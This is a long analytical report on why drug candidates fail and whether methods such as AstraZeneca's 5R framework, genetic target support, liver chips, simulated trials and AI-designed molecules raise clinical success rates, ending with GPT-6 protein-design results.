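Hidden second flaws could explain a flat success rate but not a falling one, because 11 in 100 drugs would still have succeeded even if all 27 rescued drugs had failed for other reasons. Something else may have made success harder. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points to the growing stock of cheap generic drugs, which a new drug has to beat. But the fall may not be real, since failure rates differ between databases by more than the size of the fall. Another count, of 1,055 drugs from ten large American companies between 1989 and 2002, gives a failure rate of 81%, compared with Kola and Landis's 89%.

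### AstraZeneca's five questions

AstraZeneca tried to fix several gaps at once. Between 2005 and 2010, the years in which it gave up on NXY-059, only 4% of the molecules it nominated as drug candidates were succeeding through to the end of Phase III. Its scientists reviewed the small-molecule projects from that period and reduced the lessons to five "rights", which they published in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). The company calls this the 5R framework. AstraZeneca (2021) describes the five roughly as follows:

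| Question | What the company looks for |
|---|---|
| Right target? | A strong link between the target and the disease |
| Right tissue? | Enough of the drug in the intended tissue, and the right effect there |
| Right safety? | Evidence of safety before human trials, from humanised test systems where possible |
| Right patient? | A group of patients whose genes or type of disease make them likely to benefit |
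| Right commercial potential? | Enough patients who need something better than existing drugs |

The first three check the molecule and the idea behind it. The fourth changes the candidate itself, because a drug that fails against a broadly defined disease may work in a subgroup of patients. The fifth has little to do with hidden flaws. The 2014 review added a sixth factor, the company's culture, because scientists have to be willing to end their own projects.

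AstraZeneca reported that success from nomination to the end of Phase III had risen to 19% for 2012 to 2016, and it was still citing that figure in January 2021. Few drugs complete all those stages in five years, so the 19% must combine results from different drugs at different stages, much as the industry's likelihood of approval does.

A return to normal after a bad patch could explain only a small part of the rise. Companies tend to reform when results are unusually poor, but the industry's average success rate was only 6% when AstraZeneca's was 4%, according to an Endpoints News article about Mene Pangalos, the company's departing research chief. The industry as a whole also improved much less than AstraZeneca did. Endpoints News puts the industry average for 2012 to 2016 at 4%. *The endless frontier*, a study of projects in the United States, Europe and Japan, reports a more favourable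 trend, in which failure rates fell in most phases after 2010 but stayed above those of the 1990s. In Filipova and colleagues' collection, AstraZeneca's 102 drugs from 2012 to 2016 had a clinical failure rate of 78%, compared with 87% to 95% in every other dataset from the 2000s and 2010s.

AstraZeneca says the framework puts quality ahead of quantity, but having fewer projects would not by itself explain the result. Cutting projects at random would have left the success rate at 4%. To reach 19% through cuts alone, the company would have had to drop 79 of every 100 candidates while keeping all four that would succeed, which would have required remarkably accurate selection.

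A more serious worry is that the success rate counts molecules only from nomination. If AstraZeneca tested molecules longer before nominating them, many failures would have moved to a stage the rate leaves out. There is some sign of this, since success rates of 19% from nomination and 22% from entry into trials imply that nearly nine in ten nominated molecules reach human trials, compared with about two-thirds in the CMR data on final animal studies. Moving failures earlier saves money but doesn't by itself produce more drugs. Rough totals suggest that AstraZeneca did produce more. A 4% success rate on the 142 projects in the earlier analysis gives about six successes in six years, while 22% of the later 102 gives about 22 in five. However, the two sets may not cover the same kinds of drug, and most of the 22 are projections.

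The company may also have chosen safer ideas. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a harder test. The company also now matches more of its drugs to particular patients. AstraZeneca says 90% of its pipeline takes this precision-medicine approach, up from 10% in 2009. Both changes raise the base rate, so more candidates would succeed even if the tests were no better. A shift towards cancer drugs, however, would normally lower the success rate.

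The odds of success rose from 4:96 to 19:81, a 5.6-fold increase. If easier targets and narrower patient groups doubled the odds, the company's other changes would have had to multiply them by 2.8. Nobody can say what the real split was, because there was no control group, AstraZeneca produced the figures itself, and it changed its target selection, dose modelling, safety tests and choice of patients together. Filipova and colleagues make the same point in response to Groenen, who had used the 5R results to argue that decisions matter more than animal models.

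AstraZeneca probably did get better at choosing drugs, but the figures can't show how much its miss rate fell. Lack of efficacy remained a root cause of failure under the framework, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Target discovery at AstraZeneca*. The figures also leave out good drugs that the stricter choices may have excluded. Nicholls (2018) warns in *What goes up…* that targeting research more tightly leaves less room for lucky discoveries such as Viagra, and cites an estimate that luck played a part in 24% of the drugs on the market.

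### Targets with genetic support

Some companies have gone further in choosing problems they have a good chance of solving. Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* gives the example of Vertex's work on cystic fibrosis. The disease results from defects in a single protein, a channel that carries chloride out of cells, and Vertex looked for drugs that restored the channel in cells taken from patients. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, so a sweat test could show within days whether a drug was working, and the result predicted later improvement in the lungs. Few common diseases are that simple, but genetics can still provide evidence about their causes. If people born with a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent or treat it.

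Hingorani and colleagues made the theoretical case for choosing targets this way, and Minikel and colleagues looked at what happened to real programmes. They took 29,476 pairings of a target with a disease from drugs added to a Citeline database since 2000. They counted drugs with the same target and disease as one pairing, to avoid counting a shared mistake many times. They also assembled 81,939 links between genes and traits, some from catalogues of single-gene disorders and others from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people with and without a disease. About 7% of the pairings had genetic support, meaning that one of these links connected the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one.

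The chance of getting from Phase I to the market was 2.6 times as high for supported pairings as for the rest. If 10% of programmes succeed overall, that means about 23% with support and 9% without. For 1,000 programmes entering trials:

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic support | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| No genetic support | 84 | 846 | 930 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If success is a rough guide to soundness, a check that required genetic support would have a miss rate of only 6% (54 of 900), largely because it would pass so few candidates. It would also reject 84 of the 100 drugs that succeed, and more than three-quarters of those it passed would still fail.

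Some of the 84 may lack support only because geneticists haven't found it yet. When two large studies of type 2 diabetes raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862, the number of marketed drug mechanisms with genetic support rose from five to seven out of 12.

#### Favouritism and hindsight

Companies may spend more on programmes with genetic support, which would make the evidence look more predictive than it is. Minikel and colleagues could date the launch of 38 marketed pairings with support from association studies. Of these, 18 gained that support only in the year of launch or later, so companies can't have favoured them because of it during earlier development.

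However, hindsight may exaggerate the genetic advantage. An association study usually points to a stretch of DNA containing several genes, and researchers must work out which one matters. They may favor a gene because a successful drug already targets it. Minikel and colleagues relied partly on a machine-learning model trained on well-established causal genes, which probably include some famous drug targets. But the advantage did not depend significantly on when researchers found the association, and it was larger when they were more confident they had the right gene.

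Another possibility is that genes with known links to disease simply make easier targets. To reduce this problem, Minikel and colleagues looked only at targets that had reached trials and had genetic support for at least one disease. Within that group, the odds of a drug reaching a later stage were 82% higher for diseases with genetic support than for those without, so the match between target and disease also matters.

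The result also fits a 2015 estimate by members of the same team that genetic support doubled the success rate. The investment firm Deerfield funded the newer paper, and all four of its authors work or consult for the firm. The best test would be to choose targets by genetics and wait, but programmes that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 to win approval.

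#### Where genetics helps most

Genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III and the least in Phase I, as we would expect if it helps identify drugs that work, since Phase I mainly tests safety. The advantage was more than twofold in 11 of 17 disease areas, and more than threefold for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases.

Much of the variation may depend on what the drugs do. A painkiller can work whatever caused the pain, so the genetics of arthritis may be of little use in predicting whether it will help. 42 targets account for 39% of marketed pairings, and many of them are targets of drugs that relieve symptoms such as pain or inflammation in a wide range of diseases. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support mattered less in areas where such drugs are common.

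The type of evidence matters too. Support from single-gene disorders raised success 3.7-fold. In type 2 diabetes, marketed drugs target four of the 19 genes linked to inherited forms of the disease (21%), but only three more among the 862 found through association studies (0.3%). A genetic link can improve the odds for a drug already in trials, but that doesn't make most newly linked genes good targets. The analysis also left out whether a drug should block a protein or boost it, and a drug that acts in the wrong direction could make the disease worse.

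Genetic evidence can't yet have raised the industry's overall success rate much. Only 4.8% of the pairings now in trials have support from inherited variants, barely more than the 4.2% of those that companies have abandoned.

### What a clean result from a liver chip is worth

Genetics helps researchers choose a target, but a drug with the right target can still poison the liver. Animal and human results for liver injury agree in only about 50% to 60% of cases, according to the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Ewart and colleagues' liver chip seemed to do much better, flagging 87% of the toxic drugs (its sensitivity) and passing 100% of the safe ones (its specificity).

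With so few drugs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and the specificity is even less certain. By the odds rule, this makes a big difference to what a clean result is worth:

| Safe drugs passed | Harmful drugs missed | Effect of a clean result on the odds of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 7.5 times as high |
| 60% | 13% | 4.5 times as high |
| 100% | 40% | 2.5 times as high |
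| 60% | 40% | 1.5 times as high |

For comparison, the IQ Consortium's figures imply that a clean animal result multiplies the odds by about 1.6, averaged over all kinds of harm. The chip is probably better, but 27 drugs are too few to tell by how much. Testing a few hundred drugs, including many safe ones, would narrow the range considerably.

Even a perfect liver test would do little to raise the overall success rate, for the same reason that better absorption tests did little. If safety problems cause 24% of failures, as in Harrison's data, removing every safety failure would raise the rate from 10% to only about 13%. The stronger reason to use the chip is that it could prevent injuries to volunteers and patients.

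### Moving away from animal tests

Regulators have begun to accept such tests before these questions are settled. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out required animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs, and its rule change followed in September 2026. Filipova and colleagues mention the European Commission's roadmap for ending animal tests in chemical safety assessments as part of the same trend.

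Supporters of the change often cite the high failure rate of drugs that passed animal tests. *The 5% Problem*, a review that argues for non-animal methods, concedes that the approval rate doesn't directly measure how well animal tests work. It adds that when a drug proves useless or toxic in people, the animal results were misleading. This argument is fair, but it doesn't show that non-animal methods will predict human results better.

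Groenen argues that tests on human cells are subject to the same uncertainty about which target and mechanism matter in a disease. Filipova and colleagues reply that human cells can help researchers find out, because they avoid differences between species. Both can be right, depending on the disease. Cells from cystic fibrosis patients have the defect that causes the illness, so researchers could use them to test the idea behind Vertex's drugs, but a healthy liver on a chip can't show whether a drug will slow Alzheimer's disease.

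It is also unclear which animal tests regulators could drop most safely. Filipova and colleagues cite a review by Leenaars and colleagues in which published rates of agreement between animals and people ranged from 0% to 100%, with no factor that reliably predicted good agreement. Running old and new tests side by side for several years would show whether they miss flaws in the same drugs. Companies can't make that comparison if they drop the animal tests first.

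### Simulated trials

Some companies now use computers to predict the results of human trials. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known. By October it had been right about five of six, according to *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story on KSL. It correctly predicted that Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran would fail, although Novartis had forecast peak sales of $5 billion a year. It also predicted success for a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck. The company says it uses DNA data to simulate patients who meet a trial's entry criteria, then gives them a simulated version of the drug.

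Making the predictions in advance rules out hindsight, which most studies of animal models can't do. But six predictions is a very small sample. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five right about 11% of the time, and a well-informed analyst who is right 65% of the time would do so about one time in three. Researchers would need about 50 predictions to reliably distinguish that analyst from a system that is right 83% of the time, and they would also need to know that the company hadn't picked the easier trials.

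Drug companies are still cautious. Alex Devereson of the consulting firm McKinsey told Reuters that they were "dipping their toes" into such models, partly to assess drugs before committing money. McKinsey estimates that investment in AI drug discovery was $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, but says most of it goes to areas such as molecule design rather than the harder problem of showing that a drug works.

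For now, simulated trials are unusually easy to evaluate because the real trials go ahead regardless of the simulated result. Researchers can therefore count both the failures the simulations missed and the good drugs they would have rejected, which is almost never possible with animal tests. Once companies start cancelling trials because a simulation predicts failure, they will no longer find out when such a prediction was wrong.

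## AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

Some drugs that companies discovered with AI have gone through clinical trials. None had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked the entries in its *AI drug pipeline tracker* on 18 November 2026, although the agency is reviewing one whose classification as AI-discovered is disputed.

"AI-discovered" has no official meaning. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), FDA approval records don't show whether a company used AI, so every count depends on the definition its compilers used. In an AI-designed molecule, a machine-learning system generated or chose most of the structure. In other programmes, AI picked the target and chemists found the molecule in the usual way, or software matched an existing drug to a new disease. These uses of AI address different flaws. Good design can make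 a molecule less toxic or easier to absorb, but it can't make a drug effective if its target is wrong.

### The counts so far

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, made the first count of these drugs' trial results, looking at "AI-native" biotechnology companies, which were built around AI from the start. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 such companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, only 24 had finished Phase I and ten had finished Phase II.

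| | Finished | Succeeded | Success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The Phase I rate is well above the historical range of 40% to 65% that *Redefining drug discovery* gives. The Phase II rate is too uncertain to be of much use. If AI-discovered drugs passed Phase II as often as other drugs do in Chancellor's data (28%), four or more successes out of ten would still happen about 30% of the time.

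Analysts disagree about whether those four successes, a 40% success rate, are better than the industry's usual results. Jayatunga and colleagues considered the rate comparable to historical averages. The data company PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29% and saw an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

The IQVIA Institute has since compared AI-enabled programmes with a better control group. Roland reports that over the latest three years, AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a Phase I success rate of 75%, substantially higher than the rate for other programmes at companies of the same type and size. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had finished Phase III to compare. The AI group was fairly small because IQVIA's analysts included only programmes they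 had verified as involving AI. With 40 programmes, for example, a 75% success rate would have a margin of error from 59% to 87%.

The most recent careful count of AI-enabled drugs in trials is *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. It covers the whole industry, not only cancer drugs. IntuitionLabs gives its totals as of 1 December 2025: 117 drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials, 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

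These totals don't give a success rate, because a completed trial can have a bad result. They also depend heavily on definitions. Haque and colleagues found fewer completed Phase II programmes than Jayatunga and colleagues had found two years earlier, and IntuitionLabs cites a looser count of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in trials.

### Is the Phase I advantage real?

Luck alone is a poor explanation for 21 successes out of 24. At Chancellor's Phase I success rate of 47%, a result at least that good would occur about once in 20,000 tries. At 65%, the top of the historical range, it would occur about once in 75 tries, and at 75%, about once in nine. The 75% rate is a relevant comparison because the whole industry's Phase I rate was above that in 2006 to 2008, long before any AI-designed molecule reached patients.

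Much of the industry's later decline in Phase I success rates seems to reflect companies dropping drugs for business reasons or for lack of early signs of benefit. A small AI company with only one or two drugs in trials, and investors waiting for proof that its software works, may have a stronger reason to continue after any acceptable Phase I result. IQVIA's comparison partly accounts for this difference, since other small companies also depend on a few drugs.

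Unreported failures could also inflate the Phase I success rate. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the outcomes in Jayatunga and colleagues' data come from company announcements, and that companies apply the AI label inconsistently. A firm could stop mentioning a failed drug, or stop crediting AI for it. Six unreported failures would cut the rate from 88% to 70%. Lowering it to 47% would take about 20, in addition to the three known failures, so unreported failures probably explain only part of the gap.

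Even when a trial's outcome is known, it can be hard to classify as a success or failure. In January 2020 the Japanese company Sumitomo began testing DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that it had developed with the British AI company Exscientia. Many people consider it the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials. The exploratory research had taken less than a year, compared with the industry norm of about four and a half years. Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase I because it did not meet the study's criteria, according to IntuitionLabs. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favourable, and notes that competition and business strategy often contribute to such decisions.

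The choice of problems probably matters more than the reporting. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes pursue established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety and absorption are less likely. IQVIA's data support the point about biology, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

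Jayatunga and colleagues also included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. These drugs have often already passed Phase I, so doctors know a tolerable dose. Repurposed drugs dominated AI companies' pipelines until about 2020, and they may account for a good share of the 24.

The mix of diseases, however, tends to lower the success rate of AI-discovered drugs. About half their trials were for cancer, where programmes are less likely than average to reach approval.

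*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the high Phase I rate to AI's apparent ability to help produce molecules that pass Phase I, though AI does not yet seem to help much in determining whether hitting the target treats the disease. Jayatunga and colleagues also conclude that AI is good at designing or identifying molecules with drug-like properties. This explanation is more convincing than PitchBook's suggestion that better choice of targets may be responsible, since better targets should produce a larger benefit in Phase II, where a wrong target usually shows up. The Phase I advantage is probably real, but IQVIA's 75% is a better guide to its size than 88%.

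### What a better Phase I is worth

Suppose AI raised the Phase I success rate from 47% to 85% and the later rates stayed at the levels in Chancellor's data. The likelihood of approval would be:

0.85 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.120, or 12.0%

This would be a large improvement on 6.7%, but 88% of the programmes would still fail. The table shows what other changes would do.

| Scenario | Phase I | Phase II | Likelihood of approval |
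|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor's rates | 47% | 28% | 6.7% |
| IQVIA's Phase I rate for AI programmes | 75% | 28% | 10.6% |
| Higher Phase I rate | 85% | 28% | 12.0% |
| Perfect Phase I | 100% | 28% | 14.1% |
| Higher Phase II rate only | 47% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Both rates higher | 85% | 40% | 17.2% |

Even if every drug passed Phase I, only about one in seven would win approval, because most would still fail in later phases. Similarly, when companies fixed absorption problems, most of the drugs that would otherwise have failed for that reason still had other flaws.

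A higher Phase I success rate would not lower the cost of later failures per approved drug either. At Chancellor's rates, companies take about seven programmes into Phase II for each approved drug. If 85% of programmes passed Phase I, 850 of every 1,000 would reach Phase II and 120 would win approval, so the ratio would still be about seven to one. Companies would save on Phase I trials, which are the cheapest, and on preclinical work for the drugs that would have failed in Phase I.

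These calculations assume that the extra 377 programmes that get through Phase I are as likely to succeed in later phases as the other 473, which may not be true. If the extra programmes that AI got through Phase I all failed in Phase II, there would still be only 132 Phase II successes, the Phase II success rate would fall to 16% (132 of 850), and the likelihood of approval would stay at 6.7%.

Roland makes this argument in defence of the AI programmes, whose Phase II success rate did not fall below that of their peers. Jayatunga and colleagues' data weakly support it, since a true rate of 16% would produce four or more successes out of ten only about 6% of the time. Matching the usual Phase II rate is therefore a better result than it sounds, because it suggests that the extra survivors are about as likely as other drugs to work.

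### Rentosertib

Most AI programmes used familiar targets, but rentosertib combined a new target with a new molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target and to generate a molecule that blocks it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Insilico says it went from starting the target search to Phase I in less than 30 months.

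In the Phase IIa trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, so each group had only about 18 patients. The researchers mainly wanted to measure side effects, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day, the schedule with the best result, and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those taking the placebo.

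Given its margin of error, the 98.4 mL rise could be anywhere from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. If results in the placebo group varied about as much, the 119 mL difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 124 mL either way, which just includes no effect. Picking the best of three small groups also tends to exaggerate a benefit. However, *Redefining drug discovery* reports that the improvement depended on the dose, as a real effect usually would. In *Precision oncology in the age of AI*, Yoo (2026) describes a trend toward slower decline, which is a fair reading.

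IntuitionLabs also reports a larger gain of 187.8 mL among patients not taking the standard drugs for the disease. That subgroup must have been smaller still, so the figure is less reliable than the overall result.

In the 60 mg group, which had the best lung results, only 67% of patients completed the 12 weeks of treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease that can affect the liver. The researchers concluded that rentosertib was safe and well tolerated, which seems too confident given how many patients in the 60 mg group stopped treatment. The dropouts might also have distorted the lung results if patients who were doing badly were more likely to leave.

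Insilico gave the first Phase III patient rentosertib in September 2026. The company plans to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo for a year. If it divides the patients equally and their results vary about as much as in Phase IIa, the margin of error for the difference between the groups will shrink from about 124 mL to about 40 mL. Results may vary more over a full year, but a true benefit of 119 mL should still be easy to detect. The trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

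Rentosertib has passed a small test, in 71 patients, of whether it has any effect, which most drugs with a new target don't do. In Chancellor's data, 45% of programmes that reach Phase III fail there, and such a small trial is not strong enough evidence to put rentosertib's chances much above average.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the AI-associated drug closest to approval. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps transmit inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and Takeda is developing it. Two Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on the placebo. Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large in trials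 of that size.

The FDA should decide on Takeda's psoriasis drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

Whether zasocitinib would be the first approved AI drug depends on how the term is defined. Nimbus used physics-based simulation together with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Physics-based methods use the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule should bind, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data on earlier molecules. Peter Tummino, who heads research at Nimbus, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Zasocitinib is at best a borderline case under this report's definition of an AI-designed molecule, because the physics-based methods may have contributed more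 than machine learning.

Zasocitinib also had a much easier start than rentosertib. An approved psoriasis drug, deucravacitinib, already blocks zasocitinib's target, TYK2, so researchers knew that blocking it helps patients. Zasocitinib's success is therefore little evidence that computers can pick good targets.

Zasocitinib is better evidence that AI software can help design good molecules. In a further Phase III trial, Takeda compared it directly with deucravacitinib, the other TYK2 drug. Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Since both drugs act on the same target, the difference must come from the molecules or their doses. The trial can't show whether chemists working without the software would have found an equally good molecule.

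GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma. Generate Biomedicines used AI to make it bind tightly to TSLP, a protein that triggers inflammation in the airways, and last longer in the body. In a Phase I trial with 96 patients, the antibody had a half-life of about 89 days, so patients may need an injection only every six months. The company has started two Phase III trials, each planned to enroll 786 people, and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029. An existing asthma antibody blocks TSLP, so TSLP is a much less risky target than TNIK was.

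Other encouraging results come from small trials without a placebo group. Recursion, an American AI company, reported that the number or size of bowel polyps fell by a median of 43% in 12 patients who took REC-4881 for an inherited polyp disease. Iambic Therapeutics reported that tumours shrank in five of 18 cancer patients (28%) taking its drug IAM1363, with a margin of error from about 10% to 53%.

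### Target, molecule or trial?

Researchers can attribute a drug's failure to its target only if the drug reached the target and the trial was large and long enough to detect a benefit. The best-known failures among AI-discovered drugs meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Drug | Role of AI or computation | What happened | Likeliest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293 | Chose the target | Safe, but no clear effect on eczema | Target |
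| REC-994 | Matched an existing compound to a disease | Safe, with little evidence of benefit | Unclear: the idea or a small trial |
| VRG50635 | Chose the target | A marker of nerve damage rose | Target |
| SGR-2921 | Helped design the molecule | Two treatment-related deaths | Molecule or target |

#### BEN-2293

BenevolentAI developed BEN-2293 as a skin treatment for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema. Its software searched a large network of biomedical facts and identified blocking the Trk proteins, which are involved in itch and inflammation, as a possible treatment. In April 2023, the company announced that the drug had met its safety goal in a 28-day Phase IIa trial with 91 adults but had not significantly reduced itch or inflammation.

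The simplest explanation is that the drug had the wrong target, since it seemed safe but did not measurably improve either symptom it was meant to treat. But the trial could have missed a real benefit. If half the patients received the drug, the trial had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a moderate benefit (half a standard deviation). A drug applied to the skin may also fail to reach the nerves or cells it is meant to act on, in which case the molecule or the formulation would be at fault, not the target.

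#### REC-994

Recursion found REC-994 by using software to compare images of diseased and healthy cells. The drug is an older compound that neutralises free radicals, much as the failed stroke drugs NXY-059 and tirilazad did. Recursion tested it against cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed.

Fortune (2025) reported that the mid-stage trial showed the drug was safe but gave little evidence of how effective it was. According to IntuitionLabs, the abnormal clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the higher dose and 28% of those on the placebo. With about 20 patients in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Recursion dropped the drug and two others in May 2025 as it cut back its pipeline after merging with Exscientia.

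*AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of the field's setbacks, lists REC-994 among the drugs with limited efficacy. That may be right, but a hopeful result in a small trial, followed by a round of cuts, is weak evidence that the idea behind the drug was wrong. A larger company might have paid for a second trial.

#### VRG50635

Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find a target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Its drug, VRG50635, was supposed to help those cells clear waste, which Verge expected to lower the blood level of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. IntuitionLabs quotes the company as saying that the level rose instead in an early trial. The drug also missed the trial's main efficacy goal.

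A marker that moves in the wrong direction is more informative than one that doesn't move, because a weak drug or a low dose would normally leave the marker unchanged. If the rise was not due to chance, blocking the target may harm nerve cells, the marker may not mean what Verge thought, or the molecule may have a side effect, as torcetrapib did. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge has since stopped developing drugs on its own and now works through partnerships.

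#### SGR-2921

Schrödinger, a company known for physics-based drug design, stopped developing SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from effects of the treatment in a Phase I cancer trial. The drug blocked CDC7, an enzyme that cells, including healthy ones, use to copy their DNA. The harm could therefore have come from blocking CDC7 or from another effect of the molecule.

Trials of other CDC7 drugs could help distinguish these explanations, as trials of later CETP inhibitors did for torcetrapib. Until then, the deaths show only that careful computational design can still produce a drug that is dangerous to patients. The success of zasocitinib, which came from a similar mix of methods, is equally limited evidence for the approach in general.

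#### Other stops

Exscientia ended work on EXS21546, a cancer drug that blocks the A2A receptor, in October 2023. The company said it would be hard to find a dose that helped patients without harming them, while *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to a competitor's data suggesting limited effectiveness. If the competitor's drug failed because of the target it shared with EXS21546, better molecular design could not have saved Exscientia's drug. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped another Exscientia drug, EXS4318, in October 2025 while cutting costs, so that decision is little evidence of a flaw in the drug.

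### How many results would be enough?

The named failures are too few and too unusual to show which flaws AI-discovered drugs most often have. AI chose the target for at least two of the four failed drugs in the table, although most programmes in IQVIA's data used known targets. Drugs aimed at new targets may well fail more often, but their failures also attract more attention because the companies behind them made bolder claims. *Computer-aided drug discovery* warns against the opposite mistake of treating a list of AI-assisted drugs in trials as evidence that fewer will fail.

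Researchers need a complete count of Phase II results to judge reliably whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often. If AI had doubled the Phase II success rate from 28% to 56%, about two dozen results would probably be enough to show it. IQVIA found no clear difference, so a gain that large is unlikely for the drugs tested so far. Researchers would need about 115 completed Phase II programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 28% to 40%, but Haque and colleagues found only eight. Even on the broadest count of programmes now in trials, about two-thirds would have to finish Phase II to reach 115.

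The trial results will reflect old technology by the time they arrive. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and any drug that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023 came from software at least a year or two older than that. AI has improved much since then, so the average record of these drugs may be a poor guide to the molecules companies are designing now.

Newer systems have produced almost no clinical evidence so far. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and its protein-structure program AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not started human trials of any drug by the end of July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that the company expected its first trials by the end of 2026, a year later than he had previously predicted. A drug that enters Phase I in 2027 is unlikely to have Phase II results much before 2030.

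## Molecules called validated after an early assay

The newest AI systems have hardly any drugs in human trials, so most of the evidence about them comes from the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins, some of which bound to their targets in laboratory tests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), described the tests as two rounds of experimental validation. The tests validated the claim that some of the designs bind, but they provided almost no evidence that any would work as a medicine.

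### How GPT-6 designed the proteins

In the main experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and asked it to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. For the target IL-7Rα, the model worked out how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the fit. Researchers could give instructions in plain language, such as how many coils a protein should contain.

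According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, a specialised biology program then chose an amino-acid sequence for each shape, and two others filtered out unpromising designs. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the proteins and found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9%.

| Target | Role in the body | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Promotes inflammation | 18 |
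| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow | 8 |
| PD-L1 | Restrains immune attacks, including attacks on tumours | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Helps T cells survive and multiply | 3 |
| TrkA | Helps transmit pain | 1 |

If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rate ranged from 28% for IL-17A to under 2% for TrkA. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the method would do on a new target.

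RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original tests on a different set of five targets. OpenAI replies, according to 凤凰网, that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them and on what they count as binding. If a stricter filter had removed half of the 322 designs and kept all 35 binders, the rate would have doubled with no improvement in the model. This also limits what can be inferred about GPT-6.2 from the 10.9% rate, because other programs did the filtering.

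A second experiment, in which GPT-6.2 wrote new amino-acid sequences for protein structures already known to bind, went much better. Of the designs for the protein MDM2, 85% bound to it, as did 62% of those for VEGF-A. Of 182 antibody fragments with redesigned binding loops, 128 (70%) bound to their target. Starting from a known binder makes the task easier, but the model was not simply copying, since half the amino acids in a typical VEGF-A design differed from the original.

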